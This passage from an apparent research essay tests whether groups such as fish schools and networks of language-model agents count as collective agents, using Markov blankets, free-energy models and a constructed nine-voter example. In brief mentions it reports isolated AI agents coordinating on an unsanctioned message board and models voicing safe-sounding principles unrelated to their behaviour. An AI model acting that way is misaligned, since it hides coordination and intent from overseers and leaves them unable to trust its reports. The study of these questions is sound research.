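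Larger schools found the shade better than smaller ones, spending more time in dark water. This advantage mostly disappeared when Heins turned off the rules for lining up and moving together. It also disappeared when he scored the same movements against an unrelated pattern of light, so the schools were responding to the light around them. A straight line relating the accuracy of the predicted headings to time in the dark accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation across school sizes (R² ≈ 0.90).

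That figure is less impressive than it sounds. There were only seven school sizes, and any measure that rises steadily with size could fit a straight line well. Heins fitted the line on half of the runs and calculated R² on the other half, but he had already used that second half to choose among 20 versions of the model, using a score in which R² counted for 30 per cent. He says fresh simulations with every setting held fixed would provide an independent test.

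Heins says that, with the model and its settings held fixed, it would count against his account if the estimated direction were systematically wrong, if the uncertainty did not match the errors, or if the model failed to predict how the school's movement responds to changes in sensing, spacing or social behaviour. The present model's overconfidence for large schools already counts against it by the second criterion. Heins treats this overconfidence as a limitation that a better way of combining the patches might fix.

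The most direct test is still to come. It requires a fixed rule for reading the school's belief from its physical state, including whatever part of that state stores information from earlier moments. A researcher could then predict the next belief in two ways:

school now → let the fish move → read the belief

school now → read the belief → update it by approximate Bayesian inference

If a school of fish really carries out the inference, the belief the researcher calculates should nearly match the belief read from the school's physical state, even after someone disturbs the fish or changes the light. For example, if new light should turn the belief from due north to 10 degrees east of north, the school's physical state a moment later should correspond to about 10 degrees east. Until someone finds a rule for reading beliefs from physical states that passes this test, the belief exists only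 in the researcher's calculation.

The school's preference for the dark is also an assumption. Heins shows that if the school prefers low light and several other conditions hold, the gradient's influence on the heading has the same mathematical form as a choice that minimises expected free energy one step ahead. He has not tested whether the school's movements minimise expected free energy.

### What each study could have got wrong

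The three studies take different amounts for granted, and this affects how much their results support the idea of a group-level agent.

| | Gambling group | Spin-glass network | Fish school |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the researchers imposed** | The boundary, the form of the group's model, and its beliefs and preferences | The members' models, equal trust within each pair, and updates one at a time | The fish's rules, the form of the school's model, and its preference for the dark |
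| **What they inferred** | The group's action precision | Nothing from data; they derived the group's model | The gradient at each moment, and four settings of the model |
| **What could have failed** | Recovering a known precision, which did fail above 1 | The proof, but no observation of the network could contradict it | The direction, the uncertainty and the predicted movement; the uncertainty did fail in large schools |

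The fish study ran the greatest risk of being proved wrong, because it compared a group-level belief with the true state of the world and with what the group did next, which the flock study did not do. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that a group may not have a suitable model of its environment, which could affect any study of this kind. Fitting a model to such a group would still produce numbers, so a researcher has to be able to conclude that no group model fits.

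A convincing test would therefore compare rival models and try them under new conditions. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) give an example with individual agents in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, and estimated each model's preferences together with its imperfections, such as short-sighted planning and inconsistent choices. Decision models fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Preferences inferred from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Researchers could apply the same procedure to groups by fitting a model to a team's choices in one task and then using it, unchanged, to predict the team's choices in another.

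The most important rival to a model that assigns beliefs and preferences to the group is a model built from its members. Such a model is often hard to build for people, but researchers can repeatedly describe a social situation to a language model and measure how it responds. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites work that used such measurements to predict the behaviour of whole populations of agents. The measurements have to cover the relevant group sizes, because language-model agents follow a majority less strongly as their group grows.

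Whether a model of the group or a model of its members predicts better may depend on what changes. Suppose the gambling group has a hundred members who each pick the best arm half the time, and the active agent switches from proportional voting to always following the largest vote. A group model fitted before the switch still predicts that the group will choose the best arm 50 per cent of the time, while a model of the members and the voting rule correctly predicts more than 99 per cent. If the group instead keeps its voting rule and moves to a different game, a group model that has captured the group's preferences could predict its choices without information about the members.

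## What counts as a state and a boundary in a network of AI agents

To choose between a model of a group and a model of its members, a researcher needs to know what each member had learned when it acted. Records of human teams rarely show this, because many conversations and thoughts go unrecorded. Records of AI agents can show much more of it. Many such agents are programs built around a language model, and they work together by exchanging messages, calling software tools and sharing files.

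### From text to states

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, describe this as a random process in which each new token is a draw from

p(next token | the last Δ tokens)

Here Δ is the length of the context window, the most text the model can take into account, which can be around a million tokens. Other software connects the model to the world. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that to use a tool, the model writes a structured request, and the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

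These parts fit the four kinds of state fairly well:

| Kind of state | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| **Internal** | Activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text), private reasoning, the context, and any memory that only this agent uses |
| **Sensory** | Incoming messages, tool results and the contents of files it reads |
| **Active** | Outgoing messages, tool calls and whatever it writes to files |
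| **External** | Other agents, users, websites and the computers that run the tools |

The table leaves out the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, because they usually stay fixed while the agent works.

Counting the context as an internal state is awkward because it consists mostly of copies of earlier incoming and outgoing text. A complete log of the blanket therefore nearly determines the context, and the activations follow from the context and the weights by a fixed calculation. Apart from private reasoning, someone with the log and the weights could recompute almost everything inside. Biehl and colleagues asked why anyone should say that the inside holds the beliefs if the blanket already determines them. That question applies fully here, but a practical advantage is that a researcher can restart the model from the logged text and measure how it responds.

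Stored memory could go on either side of the boundary. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), only the text the model processes can constrain its next action, so an instruction to protect privacy has no effect while it sits unread in a memory file. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats retrieval as an optional step between observing and acting. If the researcher draws the boundary around the model and its context, the memory store is external and each retrieval is a sensory event. If she draws it around the whole program, the store is internal, which is reasonable as long as only that program can edit it.

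### Logs, copies and reruns

The software that carries messages between agents can timestamp and save every message, which supplies the complete histories that the path version of the theory needs. The context window also limits how much history matters, since an agent with no other memory can't respond to text that has dropped out of the window. But a context of a million tokens is still far too long to match between runs, so the researcher has to summarise it.

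Researchers can save, copy and restart AI agents, which they can't do with a human purchasing team, so they can check a boundary directly. Suppose a team of agents is waiting for a customer's reply. A researcher saves the team and gives 400 copies the same reply, but in half of the runs she changes something the reply doesn't mention, such as the customer's budget. If the blanket is complete, the budget can't affect what the agents say to each other next. If they suggest a discount in 50 per cent of the runs with one budget and 65 per cent of the runs with the other, the gap is about three standard errors, and the log is probably missing a channel. The check works best for the team's first response, because a real customer would then react to what the team did, and a replayed message might no longer fit the conversation.

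### Copies that agree without talking

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to react to the same input in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) show how strong this effect can be in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They formed groups of four agents, each a separate call to the same model. The agents could not communicate, and each decided whether to participate in an activity. The group did best if a third of its members took part. Their prompts included an identifier, a long random number irrelevant to the task.

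Groups whose four agents had different random identifiers did about as well as if the members had chosen independently. When all four had the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91 per cent of groups with GPT-6 Sol and 88 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with the 19 and 22 per cent that independent choices would have produced. The agents behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of its range. Adding an instruction to choose at random and independently lowered these rates of agreement only to 61 and 69 per cent.

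Each answer is a separate random draw given the prompt, so the dependence should disappear once the record includes the identifier. Without the prompts, it would look like a hidden channel between the agents, so the researcher has to keep the complete input, including details that seem irrelevant. A common cause that never varies is harder to notice. When Ezaki and colleagues used identifiers that differed but began with the same time stamp, participation rose to 95 and 93 per cent. Agents that nearly always make the same choice show little correlation, so a test for independence could miss the common cause.

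The model is a common cause of the agents' decisions if it varies between the recorded groups. Suppose half of a company's teams run on a model that approves 90 per cent of requests, and the other half on a model that approves 10 per cent. Two agents in the same team then agree 82 per cent of the time, and their decisions have a correlation of 0.64, even if neither influences the other. The correlation is zero among teams that run on the same model.

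Copies of the same model also fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which at least one failed. Some shared failure is to be expected because the second agent starts from the first one's output, but the association weakened significantly when the second agent ran on a different model.

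Different models also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, possibly in part because their training data overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) judged claims by reading models' activations, and found an error correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models had more correlated errors, so using better models may make the problem worse.

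Much of this correlation may come from the tasks. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), language models had to understand their teammates in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to understand than others. This difference and each model's accuracy were enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the models erred independently. A record that includes the task can account for this part of the correlation.

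Good records solve the statistical problem, but they don't settle whether four copies that act in unison are a collective agent. A single-agent model would predict their choices very well. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, would say the copies are not a collective agent. They count a system's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, and perfectly synchronised clones can provide only redundant information. This seems right for the four copies, which in effect make one decision and report it four times. Their criterion doesn't rule out every group of copies, because different instructions or histories can give agents with the same weights different roles.

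### Shared files, short lives and people

A file that two agents share is external to each of them but internal to the pair, like the buyers' spreadsheet. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) points out that memory stores can overlap only partly, and that a single agent can switch between stores. A shared file that an outsider can also edit fits neither inside the group nor outside it, like the wheat price that connected the two traders. Calculating a graded score like Possati's density with and without the file's edits in the blanket would show how much of the connection between inside and outside runs through the file.

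METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The boundary engineers design around an agent may therefore differ from its statistical boundary.

Many agents start when a task arrives and stop when they finish it, so a network of them may never reach a steady state. A researcher can partly make up for this by repeatedly rerunning the network from the same saved state and estimating the probability of each course of events. If 30 of 1,000 reruns take a particular course, its surprise is −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. These frequencies are a poor guide to preferences, though, because a network that stops whenever it runs out of money would appear to prefer having none.

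People are the hardest part of the network to record. A supervisor who approves the agents' decisions may have learned something outside the network, and nobody can return her to an earlier state. Her presence may also change the agents. Slides from a talk at OIST (2026), a research institute in Okinawa, describe a robot called ALTER3 whose internal modules reorganise when a person is there to talk to. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a boundary found without people present may not hold when they are. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) proposes giving each person and digital agent a blanket that grows and shrinks with the interaction. That would suit a supervisor who reads every message one day and none the next, provided the record shows on which days she read them.

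### A thousand agents and a social media post

Two studies from 2026 describe networks simple enough for a researcher to write down every state. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, from November, simulates 1,000 agents, all running on the same small model, that decide whether to share a political post. A few agents share the post at the start. Each of the others learns only how many of the accounts it follows have shared it, for example "3 out of 10", and answers yes or no. Agents can't undo a share, but an agent that declines is asked again when that number rises, and it doesn't remember its earlier answer.

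The sensory states are the post and two numbers, m contacts sharing out of k, and the active state is the answer. Before predicting any cascade, the researchers put the same question to single agents 200 times for each combination of m and k, which took about two million queries per post. This gave the probability f(m, k) that an agent shares when asked. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

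1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For instance, if an agent says yes with probability 0.2 the first time and 0.5 the second, the probability that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

These measurements closely predicted the results of the full simulations, including the tipping point, the fraction of agents that must initially share a post for it to reach half the network. In a random network with an average of five contacts per agent, the tipping point ranged from about 6 to 21 per cent, depending on the post. The number of contacts who had shared a post mattered as well as the proportion. An agent shared at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, especially in networks with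 a few very well-connected agents.

Markov blankets are easy to find in such a network. Given who shared first and the complete histories of an agent's contacts and of their other contacts, the agent is statistically independent of everyone else. The blanket contains about 2 + 2² = 6 agents in a random network with two contacts per agent, and 5 + 5² = 30 in one with five. But the model of the members already predicts how far the post spreads, so a model of the network as a single agent would be worth using only if it were shorter. The study's conclusion is also limited to agents that respond only to what is in their prompt. Agents with memories and tools would be harder to predict this way.

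Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, had groups of 32 agents discuss whether a claim was true, with each agent reading only some of the others' messages. Fukushima first measured single agents with 31,824 queries. An agent's chance of choosing the correct side was approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−(h + weighted sum of the messages it has read)))

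where h is the leaning that the wording of the claim produces before the agent reads any messages. From these measurements, Fukushima predicted that groups could no longer settle on the wrong answer once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources. The prediction was on record before the groups ran, and it failed. Over 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28 to 45 per cent of the time when three quarters of the agents started out correct.

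The measured weights were good enough, but the prediction used an average h, and the claims in the experiment leaned further towards the wrong answer than that average implied. Changing h from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers an agent's chance of being right before it reads anything from 62 to 38 per cent. With each claim's own h, the same weights reproduced the results.

For a blanket test, the wording of the claim is a sensory state that all 32 agents share, and leaving it out would make them look connected. The question is a similar shared input in existing data. Fukushima reanalysed public logs of 6,400 groups of language-model agents and found that differences between questions accounted for 50 to 99.5 per cent of the variation in how many agents started out correct, depending on the model. These logs would suit a blanket test because they show what each agent had read. A researcher could check whether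 two unlinked agents answer independently, given the question and everything both had received. Any remaining dependence would point to a common cause or a channel missing from the network diagram.

### The nearest thing to a blanket test

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have run blanket detection on language-model agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) comes closest, testing whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's proposals or know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

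One of Riedl's measures is

I(group error now; group error next) − sum over agents of I(agent's number now; group error next)

where I is mutual information. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the members' separate contributions can explain. On its own, this is weak evidence of coordination. Suppose three agents guess high or low at random, learn which guess was in the majority, and all go the other way next time. The majority then predicts the next result perfectly, which is worth 0.693 nats, while each agent's guess is worth 0.131. The score is about 0.30, although the agents know nothing about each other and the announcement does all the work of combining their guesses. Riedl therefore compared the scores with those from shuffled data and from baselines without coordination.

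The main experiment had 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. About 3.5 per cent of the groups had a significant score at the 5 per cent level, which is fewer than expected by chance. The evidence for an effect was very strong when pooled across groups. So the method may show that groups of this kind tend to have some collective structure, but it can't yet be used to determine whether a particular group does, which a test for collective agency has to do.

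A third of the groups received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The numbers chosen by sets of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in these groups, and Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a collection of individuals into a collective. But these groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others. The experiment also fixed each group's membership in advance, so no boundary had to be identified.

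### Building the blanket in

Engineers can design a boundary instead of searching for one. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes a hierarchy of language-model agents with nested Markov blankets. Each agent writes its beliefs and preferences in ordinary language. Its prompt is its working memory, a searchable store holds its past experiences, and its tools hold its skills. Preferences pass down the hierarchy from human values at the outermost level, and reports of prediction errors pass up. Wen expects this to make the system safer because a lower agent's mistakes can't get past its blanket without approval from above, and several agents can check an important decision. The proposal is conceptual, and Wen describes its predictions as hypothetical.

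A Markov blanket doesn't stop mistakes, because a wrong answer in an ordinary message passes through it and still leaves inside and outside conditionally independent. Any protection would come from the approval rule. The value of extra checkers depends on how independent they are. Two agents that each fail 10 per cent of the time will both fail on 1 per cent of decisions if their failures are independent, but on about 9.5 per cent if their failures overlap as much as those of the identical models that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested.

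A designed blanket is not evidence of agency either. An engineer can give a pocket calculator program a blanket as clearly defined as any agent's by running it in a sandbox with one input channel and one output channel. A company can do much the same for a team by routing all the team's messages through a single gateway, whether or not the team is an agent.

The written preferences in Wen's design are more useful to a researcher, who can compare them with the preferences that best explain the agents' behaviour. The two could easily differ. Wen warns that a model trained on written principles may learn to give safe-sounding answers that have little to do with its behaviour, and a model that writes down its own preferences could do the same.

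## The full test worked through on nine AI agents

No study appears to have run every step of the test on one group of AI agents, so this example is constructed. Nine language-model agents repeatedly choose between two options, A and B, such as two suppliers or two ways of repairing a program. A reporter agent tells them how often each option has been succeeding. Each of the nine then sends a vote to an actor agent, which carries out the option with more votes. The voters don't see each other's votes. Waade and colleagues arranged their simulated gamblers in much the same way.

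At first, option A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and option B 30 per cent, and all the voters know this. The researcher doesn't know which of two groups she is studying:

- In case 1, the uniform group, all nine want the chosen option to succeed, but they choose carelessly. Each votes for A with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others.
- In case 2, the divided group, five agents want success and vote for A with a probability of 0.9. The other four want failure and vote for A with a probability of 0.1.

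### The record and the boundary

The researcher first chooses her variables. In every round, she records the report, the votes, the actor's choice and the result. She also keeps each agent's full prompt in case some shared detail makes the agents vote alike.

The next step is to look for a boundary. The report and the choice form a Markov blanket around the nine votes, because someone who knows both learns nothing more from the votes about whether the option will succeed. This holds for both groups, since it follows from the layout.

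The most likely error is a missing channel. Suppose the voters also read a public web page that nobody logs, and each member of the uniform group votes for A with a probability of 0.65 when the page praises A and 0.55 when it doesn't. The group then picks A 83 per cent of the time in the first case and 62 per cent in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 72 per cent, which looks unremarkable. But the researcher can hold the report fixed, change the page and rerun the group. Because majority voting amplifies anything that moves the votes, including the page, about 70 runs with each version would usually be enough to see the effect in the group's choices, whereas she would need about 370 to see it in one agent's votes.

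She then has to compare this boundary with others. A vote's only direct effect is on the actor's choice, which also depends on the other eight votes. So any set of voters has a blanket made up of the report, the choice and the remaining votes, which gives

2⁹ − 1 = 511 candidate groups

That is more than the 108 runs in the ring of twelve agents. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* accepts that a living organism has several blankets, and the researcher selects one to suit the study's goal.

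On that approach, which the 2024 paper extends to robots, someone who wants to predict the actor's choice would put all nine voters inside the boundary, because together they determine that choice. But in the divided group, this boundary hides a much clearer purpose, which a boundary around only the five agents that want success would reveal. In 99 per cent of rounds, most of those five favour A.

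### The stricter conditions

Both groups get the same result on most of the stricter conditions. Neither group produces itself, because an operator starts the agents, pays for their computing and would have to replace any that crashed. Neither has a history of selection. Both have a blanket density of 1 if there are no hidden channels.

The voters learn what their group has done only from later reports, so both groups have the causal structure of a strange particle. But their choices are too noisy for either group to qualify as one. If the actor announced its decisions to the voters, the groups would lose that structure even if they kept choosing in the same way.

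A researcher might also want to require synergy. In Riedl's number-guessing experiment, which Riedl and Rosas later summarised, groups without personas had strong synergy over time but little coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that members have in common) predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). A high synergy score would therefore not be enough to show that the nine agents form a collective agent.

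The remaining condition, acting on expected outcomes, is more informative. To apply it, the researcher needs a model that predicts what the group will do when the outcomes change.

### Fitting a single chooser

The uniform group picks A when at least five of its nine members vote for it. Adding the probabilities of five, six, seven, eight and nine votes gives

0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.733

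For the divided group, the sum depends on how many of the five success-seekers vote for A. If all five do, A wins. If four do, A needs at least one vote from the other side, which has a probability of 0.344, and if three do, it needs at least two, which has a probability of 0.052. Smaller numbers hardly matter, so the total is

0.590 + (0.328 × 0.344) + (0.073 × 0.052) = 0.707

The researcher now treats the whole group as one agent that prefers success to failure by 0.9 to 0.1. This agent already knows the success rates, so neither option would teach it anything, and the difference in expected free energy between the options is

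d = (0.7 − 0.3) × ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 0.879

With an action precision of α, the log odds of picking A are α × d. In the uniform group, the log odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 for a member and ln(0.733 / 0.267) = 1.01 for the group. A member's precision is therefore 0.46 and the group's is 1.15, about 2.5 times as high. Voting alone produces this increase, since no member has become more careful or communicated with another.

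Voting has a similar effect on real language models. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared groups of five agents that only voted with groups that also debated. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 72 per cent, voting without debate scored 77 per cent, and the best form of debate scored 74 per cent. In the paper's mathematical model, debate doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer, so letting the nine voters talk wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

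The increase depends on the voters making mistakes independently. If a shared detail in their prompts made all nine cast the same vote in half of the rounds, the uniform group would pick A only 67 per cent of the time, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.7.

In the divided group, the fitted precision is 1.00, although every member has a precision of 2.5. From outside, this group looks almost the same as the uniform one. It picks A 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for the uniform group, and a researcher would need about 4,600 rounds from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even that wouldn't reveal the division, because a uniform group whose members voted for A with a probability of 0.588 would also pick A 70.7 per cent of the time.

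A score for goal-directedness shows what the group's choices conceal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with a fitted degree of rationality, than by guessing at random. For a choice between two options in which the system picks the better one with probability p, the score is

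ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Their example is a mouse that moves towards cheese 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.19. The nine agents score as follows:

| | Uniform group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| **One member** | 0.020 | 0.368 |
| **The group** | 0.113 | 0.088 |

The uniform group is more goal-directed than its members, while the divided group is much less goal-directed than its members. The four agents whose goal is failure also score 0.368 for the goal of success, because MacDermott and colleagues assign the same score to a system that reliably avoids an outcome as to one that reliably seeks it.

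### Removing one voter

Someone with access to the group can expose the division by removing a voter and having the actor break ties at random. With eight members left in the uniform group, A gets at least five votes with a probability of 0.594 and exactly four with a probability of 0.232. The group therefore picks A with a probability of

0.594 + 0.232 / 2 = 0.710

Removing one of the success-seekers from the divided group leaves four agents that vote for A with probability 0.9 and four that do so with probability 0.1. Every pattern of votes is then as likely as the same pattern with A and B swapped, so the group picks A with probability exactly 0.500. About forty rounds would usually be enough to distinguish this from 0.710.

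The researcher doesn't have to know in advance which side an agent is on. If she removes one of the four that want failure, the divided group's probability of picking A rises to 0.810. In the uniform group, it makes no difference which agent she removes.

### Changing which option succeeds

Neither the fitted precision nor the removal test establishes that the group is pursuing success. All nine agents might simply like the letter A.

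*Superminds Test* (2026) argues that passive observation can't rigorously measure collective intelligence in large societies of AI agents. In that study, a probing agent therefore entered one such society, MoltBook, to test it. For the nine voters, the corresponding step is to change what the options lead to and see whether the group's choice changes accordingly.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in roughly this way, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. It contrasts a firm, which would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm can only adapt if it knows about the change, and the same is true of the voters. If the reporter doesn't pass on the new success rates, the group's failure to switch isn't evidence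 about what it wants.

Suppose the researcher swaps the success rates, so that B now succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The model fitted to the uniform group predicts that the group will pick A with probability 0.267. A rival model, in which the group picks A out of fixed habit, still predicts 0.733. The two models fitted the earlier choices equally well, but if the group switches to picking mostly B, twenty new rounds would typically favour the first model by more than 10,000 to 1.

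She can also make the gap between the options narrower or wider. If each member's precision stays the same, the probability of picking A changes as follows:

| Success rates of A and B | Uniform group: predicted | Uniform group: actual | Divided group: predicted | Divided group: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70% and 30%** (used for fitting) | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| **30% and 70%** | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
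| **60% and 40%** | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.581 |
| **90% and 10%** | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.943 |

Swapping the two success rates doesn't reveal the division, because both groups switch as predicted, but widening the gap between the rates does. With success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, each member of the divided group votes for its preferred option almost 99 per cent of the time, so the five nearly always outvote the four. The single-agent model doesn't predict this because it treats the group's earlier inconsistency as carelessness. If the original fit was good, about a hundred new rounds would usually be enough to detect the error. The model's error for the uniform group is so small that detecting it would take about 12,000 rounds.

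These predictions assume that the agents respond smoothly to success rates, which a researcher would have to check with real language models. She should also swap the options' names separately from their success rates, because an agent may be drawn to something unrelated to its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. But when the grid contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had the key on it, the agent picked it up in 67 per cent of runs.

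Arghal and colleagues also warn that consistent failure can reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of purpose. If the nine agents don't switch, they may have misunderstood the report, so the researcher should ask each of them which option now succeeds more often.

### The verdict, and a rival criterion

The uniform group passes as a single agent in a limited sense. A model with one fitted number predicts its choices well, including under success rates that the researcher hadn't used for fitting. The divided group passes on the original task and after the exchange, but fails when the gap widens. If either group turned out to have a fixed habit of picking A, it would fail the test of pursuit even though its blanket would be the same.

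Jørgensen and colleagues reach similar verdicts without using a Markov blanket. They count a group as an agent if treating its joint action as rational predicts its behaviour. They build one causal model of the members and another of the group, and specify how changes in one correspond to changes in the other. The group-level model must correctly predict the effects of those changes as well as ordinary behaviour.

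The result depends on what counts as rational. If a rational agent must always choose the best available action, both groups fail, because neither picks the option with the higher success rate every time. Jørgensen and colleagues allow other definitions, including approximate rationality, and the uniform group passes if the definition permits careless mistakes. Whether the divided group passes depends on how large an error the researcher accepts at success rates of 90 and 10 per cent.

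A shared goal isn't always enough either. In one of their examples, two agents each receive 1 if both choose the first action, 2 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. If both choose the first, neither gains by changing alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both actions would choose the second for both. The same could happen to nine perfectly rational voters that all want success. If eight vote for the worse option, the ninth can't change the result, so it has no reason to vote differently.

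Non-trivial agency also requires the group's policy to differ between settings. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group whose members' rules never change can't meet this requirement, provided that the group-level model keeps all the information the members act on and the members' world can realise every setting in that model. This rules out nine agents with a fixed habit of voting for A, so the researcher doesn't need to run the pursuit test on the group.

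But the proof could also exclude the uniform group. A language model with fixed weights has a fixed rule for turning text into votes. If the success rates count as an observation, changing them changes the agents' votes but not their rule. If the rates count as part of the setting, like standing instructions, the rule changes and the group can pass. The researcher has to choose between these two treatments before the test.

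Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a thermostat. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Likewise, if an operator rewrites the nine agents' prompts whenever they start failing, the system that adapts may be the agents and the operator together.

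Both approaches give the researcher a lot of freedom in relating one level to the other. The free-energy principle permits many mappings from internal states to beliefs, and Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately place few general restrictions on how changes to the members correspond to changes to the group. In research on neural networks, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. It also found perfect matches for language models that had random weights and couldn't perform the task. The proof isn't about groups, but it is a good reason to fix the mapping early and test it on new cases.

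Jørgensen and colleagues did test theirs on new cases. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's preferences, and then predicted the results of 500 further changes. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its original level. Treating the countries as agents gave an error 89 per cent lower than the baseline when the median vote decided, but 9 per cent higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Unpredictable countries do worse on this comparison, whereas with a fitted action precision, some of their unpredictability would count as carelessness.

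The causal criterion requires a definition of rationality and a causal model of the members, or at least the ability to change their circumstances. It doesn't require a steady state or a complete record of messages. It starts from a given list of the variables that make up the group, so it doesn't by itself determine who belongs. The blanket procedure does address membership, but it found 511 candidates here and needed the pursuit test to show that any of them had a goal. Neither approach requires the members to agree, so the divided group can come so close to passing both.

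The boundary check can still catch an error that the causal criterion would miss. Suppose all nine agents ignore the reporter and follow the unlogged web page, whose author recommends whichever option is succeeding. When the success rates swap, the author changes the recommendation and the group switches. In a causal model that leaves out the page, the nine agents would appear to be pursuing success, although the author is making the decision. Changing the page while holding the report fixed would reveal the mistake.
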